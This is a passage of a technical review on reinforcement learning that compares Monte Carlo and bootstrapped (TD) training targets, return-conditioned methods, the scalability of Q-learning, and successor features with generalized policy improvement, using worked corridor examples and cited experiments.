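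A third version had no ammunition to find. The evolved goals beat even a fixed goal that rewarded health and ammunition and penalized kills, yet they still gave ammunition a positive weight unless health was critically low. Ellefsen and Torresen suggest that this kept the agent moving towards objects that looked a little like ammunition, and so away from danger. If so, the weights were now a way to steer the agent and no longer described what it was supposed to achieve.

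Adapting to a new reward this way takes fewer episodes than training the predictor, but how many fewer is unclear. The paper reports 5,000 one-minute episodes for the search and about 95,000 for training the predictor. But it also reports that each of the 5,000 evaluations was an average over eight tries, which would make 40,000 episodes. In either case the agent had to practise under the new reward, unlike an agent that receives new weights.

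### Later uses of the method

*MRSch* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2024) uses changing weights to schedule jobs on a supercomputer. The measurements are the shares of processors and of fast temporary storage in use. The system recalculates the goal as jobs arrive, giving more weight to whichever resource is in greater demand. In the paper's example, four jobs take an hour each. With equal weights, the scheduler first runs the two jobs that best fill both resources together, but the remaining two don't fit side by side, so the queue takes three hours instead of the two possible with a better order. In simulations based on real job records, the system improved on existing schedulers by up to 48%.

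*Composable Action-Conditioned Predictors* (2018) describes a robot that uses camera images and planned actions to predict events such as collisions and quantities such as its speed and heading. After training, users can combine these forecasts to define new goals. Some of the training labels come from a separate system that detects doorways and road lanes, so the robot doesn't need a dedicated sensor for every measurement.

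*Neural Online Graph Exploration* (Chiotellis and Cremers, 2020) describes a later version that doesn't give the goal to the network. Its agent learns to visit all the nodes of an unknown graph by a short route. Chiotellis and Cremers used the goal vector only to weight the forecasts, and found that adding it as an input didn't help and sometimes hurt performance. However, they trained with a single goal vector, so the network couldn't learn from that input how behaviour should change with the goal. Their finding therefore doesn't show that the Doom agent could do without the goal as an input.

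DFP was also a common baseline for indoor navigation. *Benchmarking Classic and Learned Navigation in Complex 3D Environments* (2019) chose it because it was easy to implement and had done well against more complex algorithms, and added a map-like layer to make the agent's behaviour easier to interpret. In *MINOS*, Savva, Chang and colleagues (2017) tested it alongside three versions of A3C in buildings the agents had not seen. In medium-sized scans of real furnished homes, no method reached a given point in more than 20% of trials.

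*Sample Factory* (Petrenko, Huang and colleagues, including Koltun, 2020) significantly exceeded DFP's record scores on its original battle tasks, using a fast parallel version of PPO that can train on billions of game frames in a few hours. The PPO agents also had a memory and could aim more precisely, so the comparison doesn't show which training method is better. It also doesn't test changes of goal, since the reward was fixed at one point per kill, plus a little for health and ammunition.

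### Forecasts for a sequence of actions

*Self-Supervised Reinforcement Learning that Transfers using Random Features* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) also predicts distant outcomes directly, but replaces DFP's hand-picked measurements with many random functions of the state and action, computed by networks with random weights. The agent learns to predict each function's total over a period. When given a new reward, it uses linear regression to find the combination of functions that best matches the reward, then applies the same combination to the predicted totals.

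Chen and colleagues also deal with policy dependence. Their network receives a sequence of planned actions instead of one action and a goal. If the sequence covers the entire forecast period, the forecast doesn't depend on a policy, so it stays valid under any reward. The agent compares many sequences, starts executing the best one and replans as it goes.

The agent would have to search over action sequences. With Doom's 256 actions, there are about 10⁷⁷ possible sequences of 32 steps, so it could check only a tiny sample. Evaluating fixed sequences also doesn't account for the agent's ability to react to what it sees along the way, which makes some risky plans look worse than they are.

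In *Beyond Myopic World Models*, Li, Xia and colleagues (2026) use the same kind of input to predict the whole state directly, up to 100 steps ahead. Most world models chain one-step forecasts, so their errors can build up. The researchers tested 100-step forecasts for a simulated humanoid, using experience from a trained policy mixed with random actions. Their model had a squared error of 5.8, compared with 17.5 for a physics-based model that predicts step by step and 49.5 for a model trained on forecasts of at most three steps. Models like the last one also improved considerably when trained on long forecasts, so the training target seems to matter more than the network's design.

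If the agent predicts the whole state, the designer doesn't have to choose measurements in advance and can apply a new reward to the predicted state. But a single forecast of the final state leaves out rewards that the agent collects before then, so the agent would need forecasts at several times, as in DFP. The error figures also measure only forecast accuracy, and a more accurate forecast doesn't always lead to a better choice of action.

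## Observed results or bootstrapped estimates as training targets

Direct future prediction and Q-learning differ in both what they predict and how they train, so comparing their performance can't show which way of training is better. For a fair comparison, both agents should predict the same thing. Suppose two agents estimate the value of a fixed policy, one using Monte Carlo estimation and the other bootstrapping with *temporal-difference (TD) learning*, the family of methods that includes Q-learning.

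### Bias, variance and delay

Suppose exit L in the corridor now gives 8 or 0 depending on a coin toss, averaging 4, and the policy is to walk left. The agent has started in cell 1 a hundred times, so its estimate for cell 1 is close to 4. It then starts in cell 2 for the first time and earns 8. The Monte Carlo target for cell 2 is 0.9 × 8 = 7.2, twice the correct value. The TD target is about 0.9 × 4 = 3.6, the correct value, because it draws on a hundred earlier results instead of a single toss.

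Monte Carlo targets for cell 2 are either 0 or 7.2. Their average is correct, but each one is off by 3.6. The estimate for cell 1 averages a hundred tosses, so its typical error is 0.4, and the TD target for cell 2, which uses that estimate, has a typical error of 0.36. *On the Variance of Temporal Difference Learning and its Reduction Using Control Variates* (2026) derives a general version of this result. Bootstrapping lowers variance by pooling results from many states, and it helps most when the errors in those states' value estimates are weakly related.

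The drawback of bootstrapping is bias. If the stored value of cell 1 is still 0, the TD target for cell 2 is also 0 and stays too low until the agent has corrected the value of cell 1. A change in reward brings this bias back. If the reward is now either 2 or 0, depending on the coin flip, new Monte Carlo targets for cell 2 immediately average 0.9, but the TD target stays near 3.6 until the value of cell 1 has fallen.

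The methods also differ in how long the agent waits for a target. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) points out that a Monte Carlo target requires the whole episode, while a TD target is available after every step. In a task that never ends, the agent has to cut off its observations at some point, as the Doom agent does after 32 steps. But after one Monte Carlo episode, the agent can use a reward to update its estimates for every state it passed through, while one-step TD learning may need many passes to update the earlier states.

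In the mixed targets described earlier, the agent adds up n observed rewards before bootstrapping:

target = r₁ + γr₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ + γⁿV(sₙ)

An n-step target multiplies any error in the estimate V(sₙ) by γⁿ. With a discount γ of 0.9, a one-step target keeps 90% of the error and a ten-step target keeps 35%. A related method averages targets of different lengths, with a setting λ that runs from 0 (one step) to 1 (Monte Carlo).

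The best mix of observed results and bootstrapped estimates depends on the environment. If an agent can't see its full state, situations that look alike share one value, and bootstrapping spreads the resulting error. *Learning Suffers More Than the Policy Class Under Partial Observability* (2026) analyses such a case, in which the harm from bootstrapping hardly changed as λ rose to 0.95 but disappeared by 0.99. No single λ is safe everywhere, because the safe range depends on how long past events keep affecting the environment.

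*Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) compares the two targets directly. A model watches a robot attempt a task and predicts at each moment the probability that the robot will succeed. In theory, both targets have the same average. On one set of tasks, the version trained on bootstrapped estimates (TD) scored 0.87 on a measure of how consistent its predictions were within an attempt, while the version trained on observed results (Monte Carlo) scored 0.24. But the Monte Carlo version had a slightly lower squared error, 0.05 compared with 0.06.

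### Two early arguments

Richard Sutton argued for TD learning in 1988. In his test, a learner watches something move left or right at random along a row of five states until it leaves at one end. The right end counts as 1 and the left end as 0, so the correct predictions rise from 1/6 to 5/6 from left to right. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), TD learning approached the correct values faster than Monte Carlo estimation and with less data. Sutton concluded that TD learning is better when the agent finds out only many steps later whether a prediction was right.

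Michael Jordan and David Rumelhart argued in 1992 that the choice between reinforcement learning and supervised learning should depend on the environment. In Dosovitskiy and Koltun's summary, reinforcement learning may be more efficient when the only feedback is an occasional single number, while supervised learning has an advantage when feedback is frequent and has many dimensions. This fits Sutton's conclusion, which assumed an occasional single reward. In Doom, the agent's health and ammunition change every few seconds, so bootstrapping would do little to shorten the wait for feedback.

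But Jordan and Rumelhart's argument combines the choice of what to predict with the choice of training method. Feedback with many dimensions is a reason to predict several outcomes, and an agent can also learn to predict them by bootstrapping. Only the frequency of the feedback is relevant to the training method.

Dosovitskiy and Koltun add that early theory favoured Monte Carlo methods when a network or other function approximates the values. The case for TD learning rested on its performance on standard examples.

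### How bootstrapped values can diverge

One reason for the theorists' preference is that bootstrapped values can grow without limit. A textbook example needs only one adjustable weight, w. The agent's estimate is w for state X and 2w for state Y, X always leads to Y, and no reward ever occurs. The correct values are therefore 0. With a discount of 0.9 and a learning rate of 0.1, an update from X to Y changes the weight to

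w + 0.1 × (0.9 × 2w − w) = 1.08w

Each update moves the estimate for X towards its target, but the target depends on the same weight and moves further in the same direction. If w starts at 1 and the agent trains only on this transition, w reaches about 2,200 after a hundred updates.

If Y then leads to an exit with no reward, an update at Y cuts w to 0.6w. An agent that trains on its own experience passes through Y each time it passes through X, so each pair of updates multiplies w by 0.65 and the error shrinks toward zero. But a replay buffer from another policy may contain the states in different proportions, and w grows if there are seven or more updates at X for each one at Y.

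With observed results as targets, both states have a target of 0, and every update shrinks w whatever the proportions. The targets don't depend on w, so the error function is fixed, and each small enough step on the whole dataset reduces the error. The agent's behaviour may still change what it observes later, but no prediction is used to compute its own target.

Researchers call the combination of bootstrapping, off-policy data and function approximation the *deadly triad*. An agent whose reward changes can hardly avoid off-policy data if it reuses its old experience. Abraham, Shi and Finn (2026) show in *Long-Horizon Q-Learning* how wrong the learned values can become. They trained a simulated humanoid to cross a giant maze with rewards of −1 or 0, so no correct value can be above zero. In 14 of 15 runs with one-step TD learning, the average value rose above zero, and values grew to more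 than 900.

Bootstrapped targets can also do milder damage, without causing divergence. *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL* (Fu, Rybkin and colleagues, 2025) found that small networks trained on larger batches fitted their targets better but did worse on transitions held out from training. To find the cause, the researchers trained a second network only to fit the first one's targets. When the first network was small, even a large second network did badly on held-out transitions. The problem was therefore mainly in the targets, which were better when the first network was larger.

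### Joining parts of different trajectories

In return, bootstrapping lets the agent combine pieces of experience into a better path than any it has observed, which is called *stitching*. Suppose the agent has recorded two trips that cross at a junction, J. The first starts at A, goes to J and turns left to an exit that gives 1. The second starts at B, goes to J and turns right to an exit that gives 10. The agent also knows that a side door at A gives 3.

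| Training target for going from A to J | Estimated value |
|---|---|
| Observed result of the first trip | 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 |
| Bootstrapped from the average result at J | 0.9 × 5.5 = 4.95 |
| Bootstrapped from the best action at J (Q-learning) | 0.9 × 10 = 9 |

The Monte Carlo agent takes the side door and earns 3. The Q-learning agent goes to J, turns right and earns 10, although no recorded trip led from A to that exit. The Monte Carlo agent would also turn right if it started at J, since it has seen both results there. It undervalues only the steps that lead to J. If it can keep acting, it may discover this mistake by trying J again, but an agent with a fixed dataset can't.

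Stitching is especially useful after the goal changes, because old experience may contain every piece of the behaviour the new goal requires but no complete example of it.

Trajectories rarely cross exactly when states are images or a robot's joint positions. *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?* (Bortkiewicz, Pałucki et al., 2025) compares an ant walking on paper, whose path often crosses itself, with a fly in a room, whose path hardly ever does. To connect trajectories that don't cross, a network must treat nearby states as similar, and this may allow some stitching without bootstrapping.

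The experiments used an agent that carries boxes to targets on a grid. In one setting, the agent trained on moving boxes between adjacent quarters of the board and was tested on moving them to the diagonal quarter. In another, some boxes were already on their targets during training, but the agent had to move all of them in the test. In many cases, Monte Carlo methods did nearly as well as TD methods on the second test. The diagonal test was harder, and performance fell quickly as the number of boxes grew. Even TD methods could fail, because an agent that dropped one box early created an arrangement it had never seen in training.

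TD methods stitched slightly better overall, but network size mattered much more than the training target. These agents collected their own data in an environment without randomness, so the result may not hold for a fixed dataset with gaps.

### Predicting the action from the desired result

Another family of methods trains on observed results but reverses the prediction. The network takes in a state and a desired result, and outputs an action. During training, the result that actually followed is used as the desired result. If the agent turned left and later earned 4, "left" is the correct output for "earn 4 from here".

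*Upside-down reinforcement learning*, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2019, takes as input a desired total reward and a time in which to earn it. *Decision transformers*, which Lili Chen and colleagues introduced in 2021, also take in the recent history of states and actions, and use the same kind of network as language models. *Goal-conditioned supervised learning*, which Ghosh and colleagues proposed in 2019, takes as input a state to reach.

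The user changes the goal by changing an input, and the effect depends on what that input specifies. If exits L and R of the corridor give rewards of 4 and 2, an agent trained on total rewards learns to go left when asked for 4 and right when asked for 2. When the reward at L drops to 1, a request for 4 still sends the agent left. Its training labels contain the old reward, so they become outdated, as Monte Carlo values do, and someone has to relabel the episodes and retrain the network. An agent trained on which exit it reached can take "exit R" as its new goal without retraining.

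These methods can also choose a worse action because it occasionally produces a high reward. Suppose an agent can take a certain 3 or a gamble that gives 10 one time in ten and otherwise nothing. If the dataset contains 100 episodes of each choice, about 10 episodes end with a reward of 10, and all of them are gambles. An agent asked for 10 therefore always gambles and earns 1 on average. Ordinary regression from actions to rewards estimates 3 for the certain option and about 1 for the gamble, so an agent that picks the action with the higher estimate takes the certain 3.

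The cause is the quantity the network learns. For a desired result z, by Bayes' rule,

P(action | state, z) ∝ P(z | state, action) × P(action | state)

where the last factor is how often the dataset contains that action. The network learns which actions came before a result, which can be very different from which action gives the best average result. More data doesn't help, since it only makes the estimate of this probability more precise.

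Goals defined as reaching a particular state are affected too. Suppose one route always reaches the goal and another reaches it one time in ten. If both routes are equally common in the data, the agent takes the unreliable one one time in eleven. If the unreliable route is ten times as common, the agent takes it half the time.

One fix is to label each episode with the average reward for its behaviour instead of the reward it earned. In the example, every gamble gets the label 1, so an agent asked for the highest label, 3, chooses the certain option. In 2022, Paster, McIlraith and Ba proposed grouping episodes by features that don't depend on chance and averaging the rewards within each group. Other researchers take the labels from a learned value function, which also allows stitching but brings back bootstrapping and its problems.

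Without such repairs, the methods are sound only under strict conditions. Brandfonbrener and colleagues proved in 2022 that a return-conditioned agent earns close to the return it is asked for if the environment is nearly deterministic, the dataset contains that return often enough from each starting state, and the agent lowers its request by each reward it receives. The largest possible shortfall shrinks to zero as the environment becomes fully deterministic.

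The crossing example does not meet the condition on the data, because no trip from A earned 10. Bortkiewicz and colleagues likewise note that goal-conditioned supervised learning is simpler and more stable because it does not bootstrap, but that it may lack stitching unless the designer adds it to the training data. In the experiments with very deep networks described earlier, Wang and colleagues found that goal-conditioned supervised learning never succeeded in some environments, though it was somewhat useful for moving objects with a robot arm.

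### Whether Q-learning scales

Researchers disagree about whether more data and larger networks can enable bootstrapped value learning to solve harder problems. *Q-learning is not yet scalable*, a 2025 post by Seohong Park, argues that they can't yet do so for tasks of more than about 100 meaningful decisions. Park blames the build-up of errors over bootstrapped targets described earlier. If each one-step target were too high by 0.01, an undiscounted value 4,096 steps from the end would be too high by about 41. With 64-step targets, the errors would build up over only 64 targets, and the same bias per target would add up to 0.64.

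Park also points out that the best-known successes of reinforcement learning, in board games and language models, mostly rely on fresh data from the current policy rather than on one-step TD learning. This is weaker evidence, because fresh data is easy to generate in both fields.

The post draws on the experiments described earlier, in which Park and colleagues found that standard methods stalled even with a billion transitions. The researchers tried nine kinds of fix, including larger batches, other network designs and five times as much training, but none helped consistently. The same methods did well on versions of the tasks with fewer objects, so the way the data was collected probably didn't cause the problem.

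*Transitive RL* (Park, Oberai and colleagues, 2025) then compared training targets on three of these tasks, keeping most other settings the same. Its own method, like that of Chowdhury and colleagues, joins shorter paths. The table shows success rates.

| Task | One-step TD | Monte Carlo | Transitive RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid in a giant maze | 3% | 79% | 79% |
| Puzzle with 20 buttons | 19% | 47% | 97% |
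| Puzzle with 24 buttons | 13% | 37% | 51% |

Monte Carlo training beat one-step TD learning on every task, even though the data came from aimless behaviour, so an agent would seem to need to combine parts of different trajectories. TD learning with several steps did as well as the new method when the researchers tuned the number of steps for each task. The environments were deterministic, which favours this version of Monte Carlo training. It trains only on states the agent later reached, so in a random environment it would have the same bias as hindsight goals.

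The large gains from deeper networks came with contrastive training, which is a form of classification and also avoids bootstrapping. In one humanoid maze, Wang and colleagues saw further improvement at 256 and 1,024 layers. But in the *Transitive RL* comparison, contrastive training succeeded in 62% of trials in the giant maze and at most 1% on the puzzles.

Classification alone doesn't seem to explain the gains either. In their horizon study, Park and colleagues trained bootstrapped values as a classification problem, by sorting them into ranges, and found no significant improvement.

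Longer targets have drawbacks too. In the crossing example, a two-step target for going from A to J includes the first trip's poor turn, so the estimate falls from 9 back to 0.9 and the trips are no longer stitched together. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies three ways shortening the chain can make it impossible to tell which policy is best.

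Abraham and colleagues propose a way to use long trajectories without this loss. They keep the one-step target and add two penalties. Both are based on the fact that acting optimally from now on is, on average, at least as good as following a recorded trajectory for a while and then acting optimally. The first penalty raises a stored value if it is lower than a recorded path shows to be possible. The second lowers a later value if it implies that the agent could have done better from an earlier state than the best value stored there.

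On the five giant-maze tasks, one-step TD learning never succeeded. Multi-step TD learning reached its highest success rate, 38.4%, with four steps and fell to 6.1% with 64, while the new method reached 75.7% with trajectories of 64 steps. The new method also kept the values within the possible range, and it slowed training by an average of 4.7% in the main experiments.

The penalties are valid only on average, so a lucky trajectory can push a value too high. When the researchers added noise to the agent's actions, the method still did at least as well as one-step TD learning. They didn't test what happens when the reward changes. If the reward fell, the agent would have to relabel its stored trajectories before training on them, or the old rewards would keep the values too high.

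Other defenders of Q-learning use a different meaning of "scale". Rybkin, Nauman and colleagues (2025), in *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably*, showed that small experiments can predict how much data and computation TD methods need to reach a given performance. If σ is the number of training updates per step of experience, the data required is roughly

D(σ) = D_min + (β/σ)^α

where the researchers fit D_min, α and β to the results. More computation can therefore replace some data, but never below the floor D_min. The rule held for three algorithms on several sets of simulated control tasks. It doesn't contradict Park, whose claim is about much longer tasks on which performance stops improving.

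In *What Does Flow Matching Bring To TD Learning?*, Agrawalla, Nauman and Kumar (2026) change the network instead of the target. Their network starts from a random number and moves it towards the value in several small steps. It is trained at each step, so later steps can correct earlier errors. When the agent trained many times on each piece of data, this doubled performance and made learning five times as data-efficient.

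Agrawalla and colleagues attribute part of the gain to the network's ability to adapt to moving targets by adjusting the small steps while keeping most of what it has learned. A new reward also moves the targets, so the design might speed up relearning, but their experiments kept the reward fixed.

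## Successor features: predicting outcomes for a fixed policy

The Doom agent waits to observe what happens, so its forecasts extend only a few seconds ahead. An agent with successor features forecasts outcomes over its whole future and updates the forecasts after every step, just as Q-learning updates values. However, each set of forecasts describes only one policy.

### From counting states to counting features

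Dayan (1993), in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*, argued that an agent should treat two states as similar if similar states tend to follow them. For example, two spots on either side of a wall are close together on a map, but an agent may end up in very different places depending on which spot it starts from. Dayan's *successor representation* is the quantity M from the start of the report, with states as the outcomes. Each state therefore has a list of forecasts, one for every state in the environment.

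An agent that knows the transitions can calculate M directly. If T is the table of probabilities of moving from one state to another in one step under the agent's policy, then T² gives the probabilities for two steps, T³ for three, and so on. Adding them up with the discount gives

M = T + γT² + γ²T³ + … = T(I − γT)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix. The agent can then look up the long-run consequences of its policy without simulating them. But if one transition changes, so does the entry for every state from which the agent would have passed through it.

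M also becomes very large. A grid of 100 by 100 cells has 10,000 states, so M has 100 million entries, most of which have nothing to do with the reward. Barreto and colleagues therefore use a short list of features, φ, for what happened in one step, with reward weights w, so that r = φ · w. Substituting this into the definition of a Q-value gives

Q(s, a) = E[ φ₁ · w + γφ₂ · w + γ²φ₃ · w + … ] = E[ φ₁ + γφ₂ + γ²φ₃ + … ] · w = ψ(s, a) · w

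where E is the average over chance and the subscripts number the steps. The list ψ(s, a) contains the successor features.

The corridor has ten transitions, but only two of them give a reward, so two features are enough. The feature vector is (1, 0) when the agent leaves by L, (0, 1) when it leaves by R, and (0, 0) at every other step. The original weights are (4, 2).

The weights can be moved outside the average only if they stay constant over the time the agent looks ahead. Successor features add up events across all future times, so they contain no record of when each event will happen. In the simulations of *A mechanistic theory of planning in prefrontal cortex*, an agent with a successor representation adapted to rewards that changed between trials but failed to intercept a goal that moved during a trial.

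### How the agent learns the forecasts and the weights

Successor features obey a *Bellman equation*, which expresses a long-run quantity as what happens in the next step plus the discounted long-run quantity after it:

ψ(s, a) = E[ φ + γψ(s′, π(s′)) ]

Here π(s′) is the action that the policy chooses in the next state. The agent can therefore learn ψ with an update like the one for Q-values:

ψ(s, a) ← ψ(s, a) + α [ φ + γψ(s′, π(s′)) − ψ(s, a) ]

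Suppose the policy is to go left and the agent steps from cell 3 to cell 2. It hasn't left the corridor, so φ is (0, 0). If its forecast for going left from cell 2 is (0.9, 0), the target for cell 3 is 0.9 × (0.9, 0) = (0.81, 0).

The reward doesn't appear in this update, so a new reward alone doesn't make any forecast wrong. When the policy changes, however, the forecasts become outdated, and the agent has to relearn them through the same chain of bootstrapped targets that slows Q-learning. Successor features can also diverge, as Q-values can.

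If nobody announces the new reward weights, the agent can find them by regression, choosing the w that minimizes

Σₜ ( rₜ − φₜ · w )²

Learning the reward weights needs no bootstrapping, because the agent observes the reward and the features in the same step. An agent with successor features therefore usually learns to predict outcomes by bootstrapping from its own later estimates, but learns the reward weights from observed rewards.

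The regression can only find separate weights for features that the agent has seen vary independently. For example, if every object an agent has picked up was either an orange box or a blue triangle, it can't tell whether the reward depends on colour or shape.

### The corridor with one stored policy and with two

When L drops to 1, the weights become (1, 2). The table shows each action's score under these weights, using exact forecasts for two policies, "go left" and "go right". Each score assumes that the agent takes the action once and then follows the policy.

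| Cell | Step left, then go left | Step right, then go left | Step left, then go right | Step right, then go right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.73 | 1.18 | 1.46 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.66 | 1.31 | 1.62 |
| 4 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 1.46 | 1.80 |
| 5 | 0.66 | 2.00 | 1.62 | 2.00 |

As described earlier, the two columns that end with "then go left" show that an agent with forecasts only for that policy corrects its choice in cell 5 alone.

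Each round of re-evaluation then corrects one more cell. Once the agent goes right in cell 5, for example, the forecast for stepping right from cell 4 changes from (0.59, 0) to (0, 0.9), and its score rises from 0.59 to 1.80. The agent needs no further information about the reward for these rounds, but it has to walk through the corridor again or replay stored transitions.

An agent with forecasts for both policies compares all four scores in each row and chooses correctly in all five cells at once. But it must already have learned the policy "go right", for example because R used to give more than L. An agent that has only faced the weights (4, 2) would have had no reason to learn it.

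### Generalized policy improvement

Choosing the action that scores best under any stored policy is called *generalized policy improvement* (GPI):

π(s) = the action a with the highest maxᵢ ψᵢ(s, a) · w

where i runs over the stored policies. Barreto and colleagues proved that if every stored Q-value is within ε of the correct one, the resulting policy satisfies

Q(s, a) ≥ maxᵢ Qᵢ(s, a) − 2ε / (1 − γ)

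With exact forecasts, the new policy is therefore at least as good as every stored policy in every state. This is because taking the best-scoring action and then following the best stored policy for it is at least as good as following any stored policy from the start. Choosing actions this way again at each later step can't make the result worse. Errors matter more when the discount is close to 1. At 0.9, an error of 0.05 in the Q-values could reduce the agent's return by up to 1, half the reward at R.

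GPI can also produce behaviour that no stored policy contains. Suppose both exits give a reward of −1, so the weights are (−1, −1). Each stored policy walks to an exit and receives this penalty. Under GPI, the agent steps right in cell 1, because walking all the way to R delays the penalty and discounts it to 0.66. In cell 2, it steps left, because walking to R from cell 1 takes even longer and discounts the penalty to 0.59. The agent therefore moves back and forth between cells 1 and 2 forever and never receives the penalty, which is the best it can do.

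But GPI can miss a reward when reaching it takes more than one step that no stored policy would take. Suppose a third exit, U, lies two steps up from cell 3 and starts to give 10. After one step up, both stored policies would return to the corridor, so the forecast for stepping up doesn't include leaving by U. The agent therefore never goes there, even if "left by U" is one of its features. The guarantee still holds, because it compares the agent only with its stored policies.

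Barreto and colleagues also bound the gap between GPI and the best policy for the new reward. If each stored policy is the best one for its own weights wⱼ, the gap is at most

2 / (1 − γ) × ( φ_max × minⱼ ‖w − wⱼ‖ + ε )

where φ_max is the largest possible length of the feature vector. The agent thus has a better guarantee if it has already solved a task with similar weights. The bound can be very loose, though. If the corridor agent stored its policies under the weights (4, 2) and (1, 2), and the new weights are (2, 2), the bound is 20, although no policy can earn more than 2. In fact GPI loses nothing here, since it walks to the nearest exit.

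The agent can also use the distance between weights to decide which policies to keep. Barreto and colleagues suggest storing a new policy only if its weights are far enough from those already stored, or replacing the policy with the closest weights when memory is full. Limiting the number of stored policies saves computation, which grows in proportion to that number because the agent evaluates every stored policy at every step.

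### Tests against Q-learning

Barreto and colleagues tested the method in four connected rooms, where an agent had to reach a goal while collecting good objects and avoiding bad ones. The rewards for the three classes of object changed at random every 20,000 steps, making 250 tasks. At each change, the agent stored its forecasts and started learning a new set.

The agent earned more than twice the average return of a method that reused old policies without successor features. That method earned about twice as much as ordinary Q-learning. Versions of the agent that learned their features from data collected by Q-learning in the first 20 tasks reached good performance sooner than a version given exact features. Barreto and colleagues suggest that the learned features were active in more situations and so gave more frequent feedback.

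In another test, a simulated two-jointed arm trained to reach four targets also got better at reaching eight others. However, its features were the distances to all 12 targets, so the designers had already supplied the information needed to reach the other eight.

In *Advantages and Limitations of using Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, Lehnert, Tellex and Littman (2017) made a more direct comparison between fitted Q-iteration and a successor-feature agent that was as similar to it as possible. Fitted Q-iteration is a version of Q-learning that collects a batch of transitions and fits its values to all the targets together. Both agents used tables that could represent the correct answers exactly. The successor-feature agent stored only one set of forecasts and didn't use GPI.

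The agents moved through a 10-by-10 grid, with a 5% chance of slipping sideways at each step and a reward of 1 at the goal. When the goal stayed in one place, both learned a good route, but the agent with successor features was slower because it also had to learn where the reward was.

The ranking reversed when the goal moved. Every 100 episodes, Lehnert and colleagues moved the goal to another corner and the start to the diagonally opposite one, so the shortest route was always 18 steps. Over 20 runs, episodes averaged 34.5 steps with successor features and 99.5 with fitted Q-iteration.

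Each time the goal moved, both agents acted almost entirely at random, then gradually reduced the rate of random actions to 10%. The successor-feature agent needed this early exploration. In a test with the rate fixed at 30%, it learned the initial task but reached the 200-step limit when the goal moved to another corner. It did well again only when a goal similar to the original one came back. Its forecasts were still for a policy that headed to the old corner, and it didn't explore enough to replace them.

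The agent with successor features also had an advantage unrelated to its forecasts. Lehnert and colleagues reset its reward weights to zero at each change, while fitted Q-iteration kept its old values. The reset requires knowing that the reward has changed, which an agent would have to detect if the change were unannounced. In a test with smaller moves of the goal, an agent that kept its forecasts did much better than one that reset everything, so the reset doesn't explain the whole benefit.

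Lehnert and colleagues conclude that successor features are unsuitable for transfer between tasks with different best policies. They give an example in which the best action in one state stays the same, but its forecast changes because the agent should act differently in the next state. This objection is sound for an agent that reuses a single set of forecasts, as the corridor example shows, but it is weaker for an agent that stores several policies and combines them with GPI.

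### Evidence that people use both forecasts and planning

Neuroscientists are interested in the successor representation partly because the brain could learn it in a similar way to values. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* argues that learning the successor representation through temporal-difference learning could explain some choices that look planned.

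The 2017 experiment by Momennejad and colleagues, described at the start of the report, suggested that people combine stored forecasts with step-by-step planning. Participants took longer to answer after a change in transitions than after a change in rewards, which fits this idea. In a second experiment, participants chose their own way through the rooms of a castle, and again adapted better to changed rewards than to changed transitions.

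Because stored forecasts depend on the policy, they should also fail after some changes in reward. Kahn and Daw (2025) tested this in *Humans rationally balance detailed and temporally abstract world models* with 100 people playing a treasure-hunting game. In each round, players chose one of two islands and then one of two boats there. Each boat had its own hidden chance of giving treasure. Between rounds, a random boat visited players at home and either gave treasure or did not. Players could use this information to choose an island only if they knew which boats belonged to which island.

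Suppose the boats on island A give treasure with probabilities 0.15 and 0.85, and those on island B with probabilities 0.325 and 0.675. A player who has learned to pick the better boat on each island should go to A. The table shows what happens when the player re-scores the islands after two changes, still assuming the old choice of boats.

| | Boats on A | Boats on B | Re-scored value of A | Re-scored value of B | Best island |
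|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.15, 0.85 | 0.325, 0.675 | 0.85 | 0.675 | A |
| Better boats stay the same | 0.325, 0.675 | 0.15, 0.85 | 0.675 | 0.85 | B |
| Better boats change | 0.85, 0.15 | 0.675, 0.325 | 0.15 | 0.325 | A |

If the better boat on each island stays the same, re-scoring leads the player to the correct island. If the better boats change, the player wrongly goes to B, even though only the rewards have changed.

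Kahn and Daw fitted a model that combined stored forecasts, step-by-step planning and directly learned values. People's choices showed signs of all three. After changes that didn't affect which boats were better, stored forecasts had 60% of the combined weight of forecasts and planning. After changes that did, their share was 34%. People seem to rely less on stored forecasts when those forecasts are misleading. The shift appeared in 93 of the 100 individual estimates, but the fitting method pulls these estimates towards the group average, so the count overstates how consistent people were.

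### Rewards that aren't weighted sums

An agent with successor features can re-evaluate its policy only for rewards that its features can express. *A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists this as one of the method's two main limitations. The other is that the method cannot directly produce the best policy for an arbitrary new reward. Agents can learn features instead of receiving them from a designer, but *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) notes that the guarantees still assume the same features can express future rewards.

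Even when the features include everything relevant, a weighted sum of them may not be able to represent the reward. Suppose an agent collects objects that are orange or blue and shaped like boxes or triangles. Orange boxes and blue triangles give a reward of 1, while blue boxes and orange triangles give −1. No set of weights for the two colours and two shapes can reproduce these rewards. The best linear fit gives every object a reward of 0, so the agent has no reason to prefer any of them.

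Reinke and Alameda-Pineda (2021), in *Successor Feature Representations*, solve this by forecasting how often each combination of features will occur, with later occurrences discounted. If ξ(s, a, φ) is this forecast for a combination φ, then

Q(s, a) = Σ_φ ξ(s, a, φ) × R(φ)

where R can assign any reward to each combination. The agent learns ξ by bootstrapping and can use it with GPI. When there are finitely many combinations, the method is equivalent to ordinary successor features with a separate feature for each one. The four kinds of object need only four forecasts per action, but objects with ten yes-or-no properties would need 1,024.

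Reinke and Alameda-Pineda tested this on 300 object-collecting tasks. Ordinary successor features did about as well as the new method when the reward function was almost a weighted sum, but yielded less than half as much reward when it was furthest from a weighted sum.

In a driving task, the reward depended on the car's distance from three markers and was highest at certain distances. The new method did best, and ordinary successor features did worse than Q-learning. The new method divided each distance into ranges and forecast them separately, which works only if the reward is a sum of one part for each marker. When the agents had to learn their own features in the object-collecting tasks, the new method and ordinary successor features performed about equally well, so the advantage depends on starting with good features.

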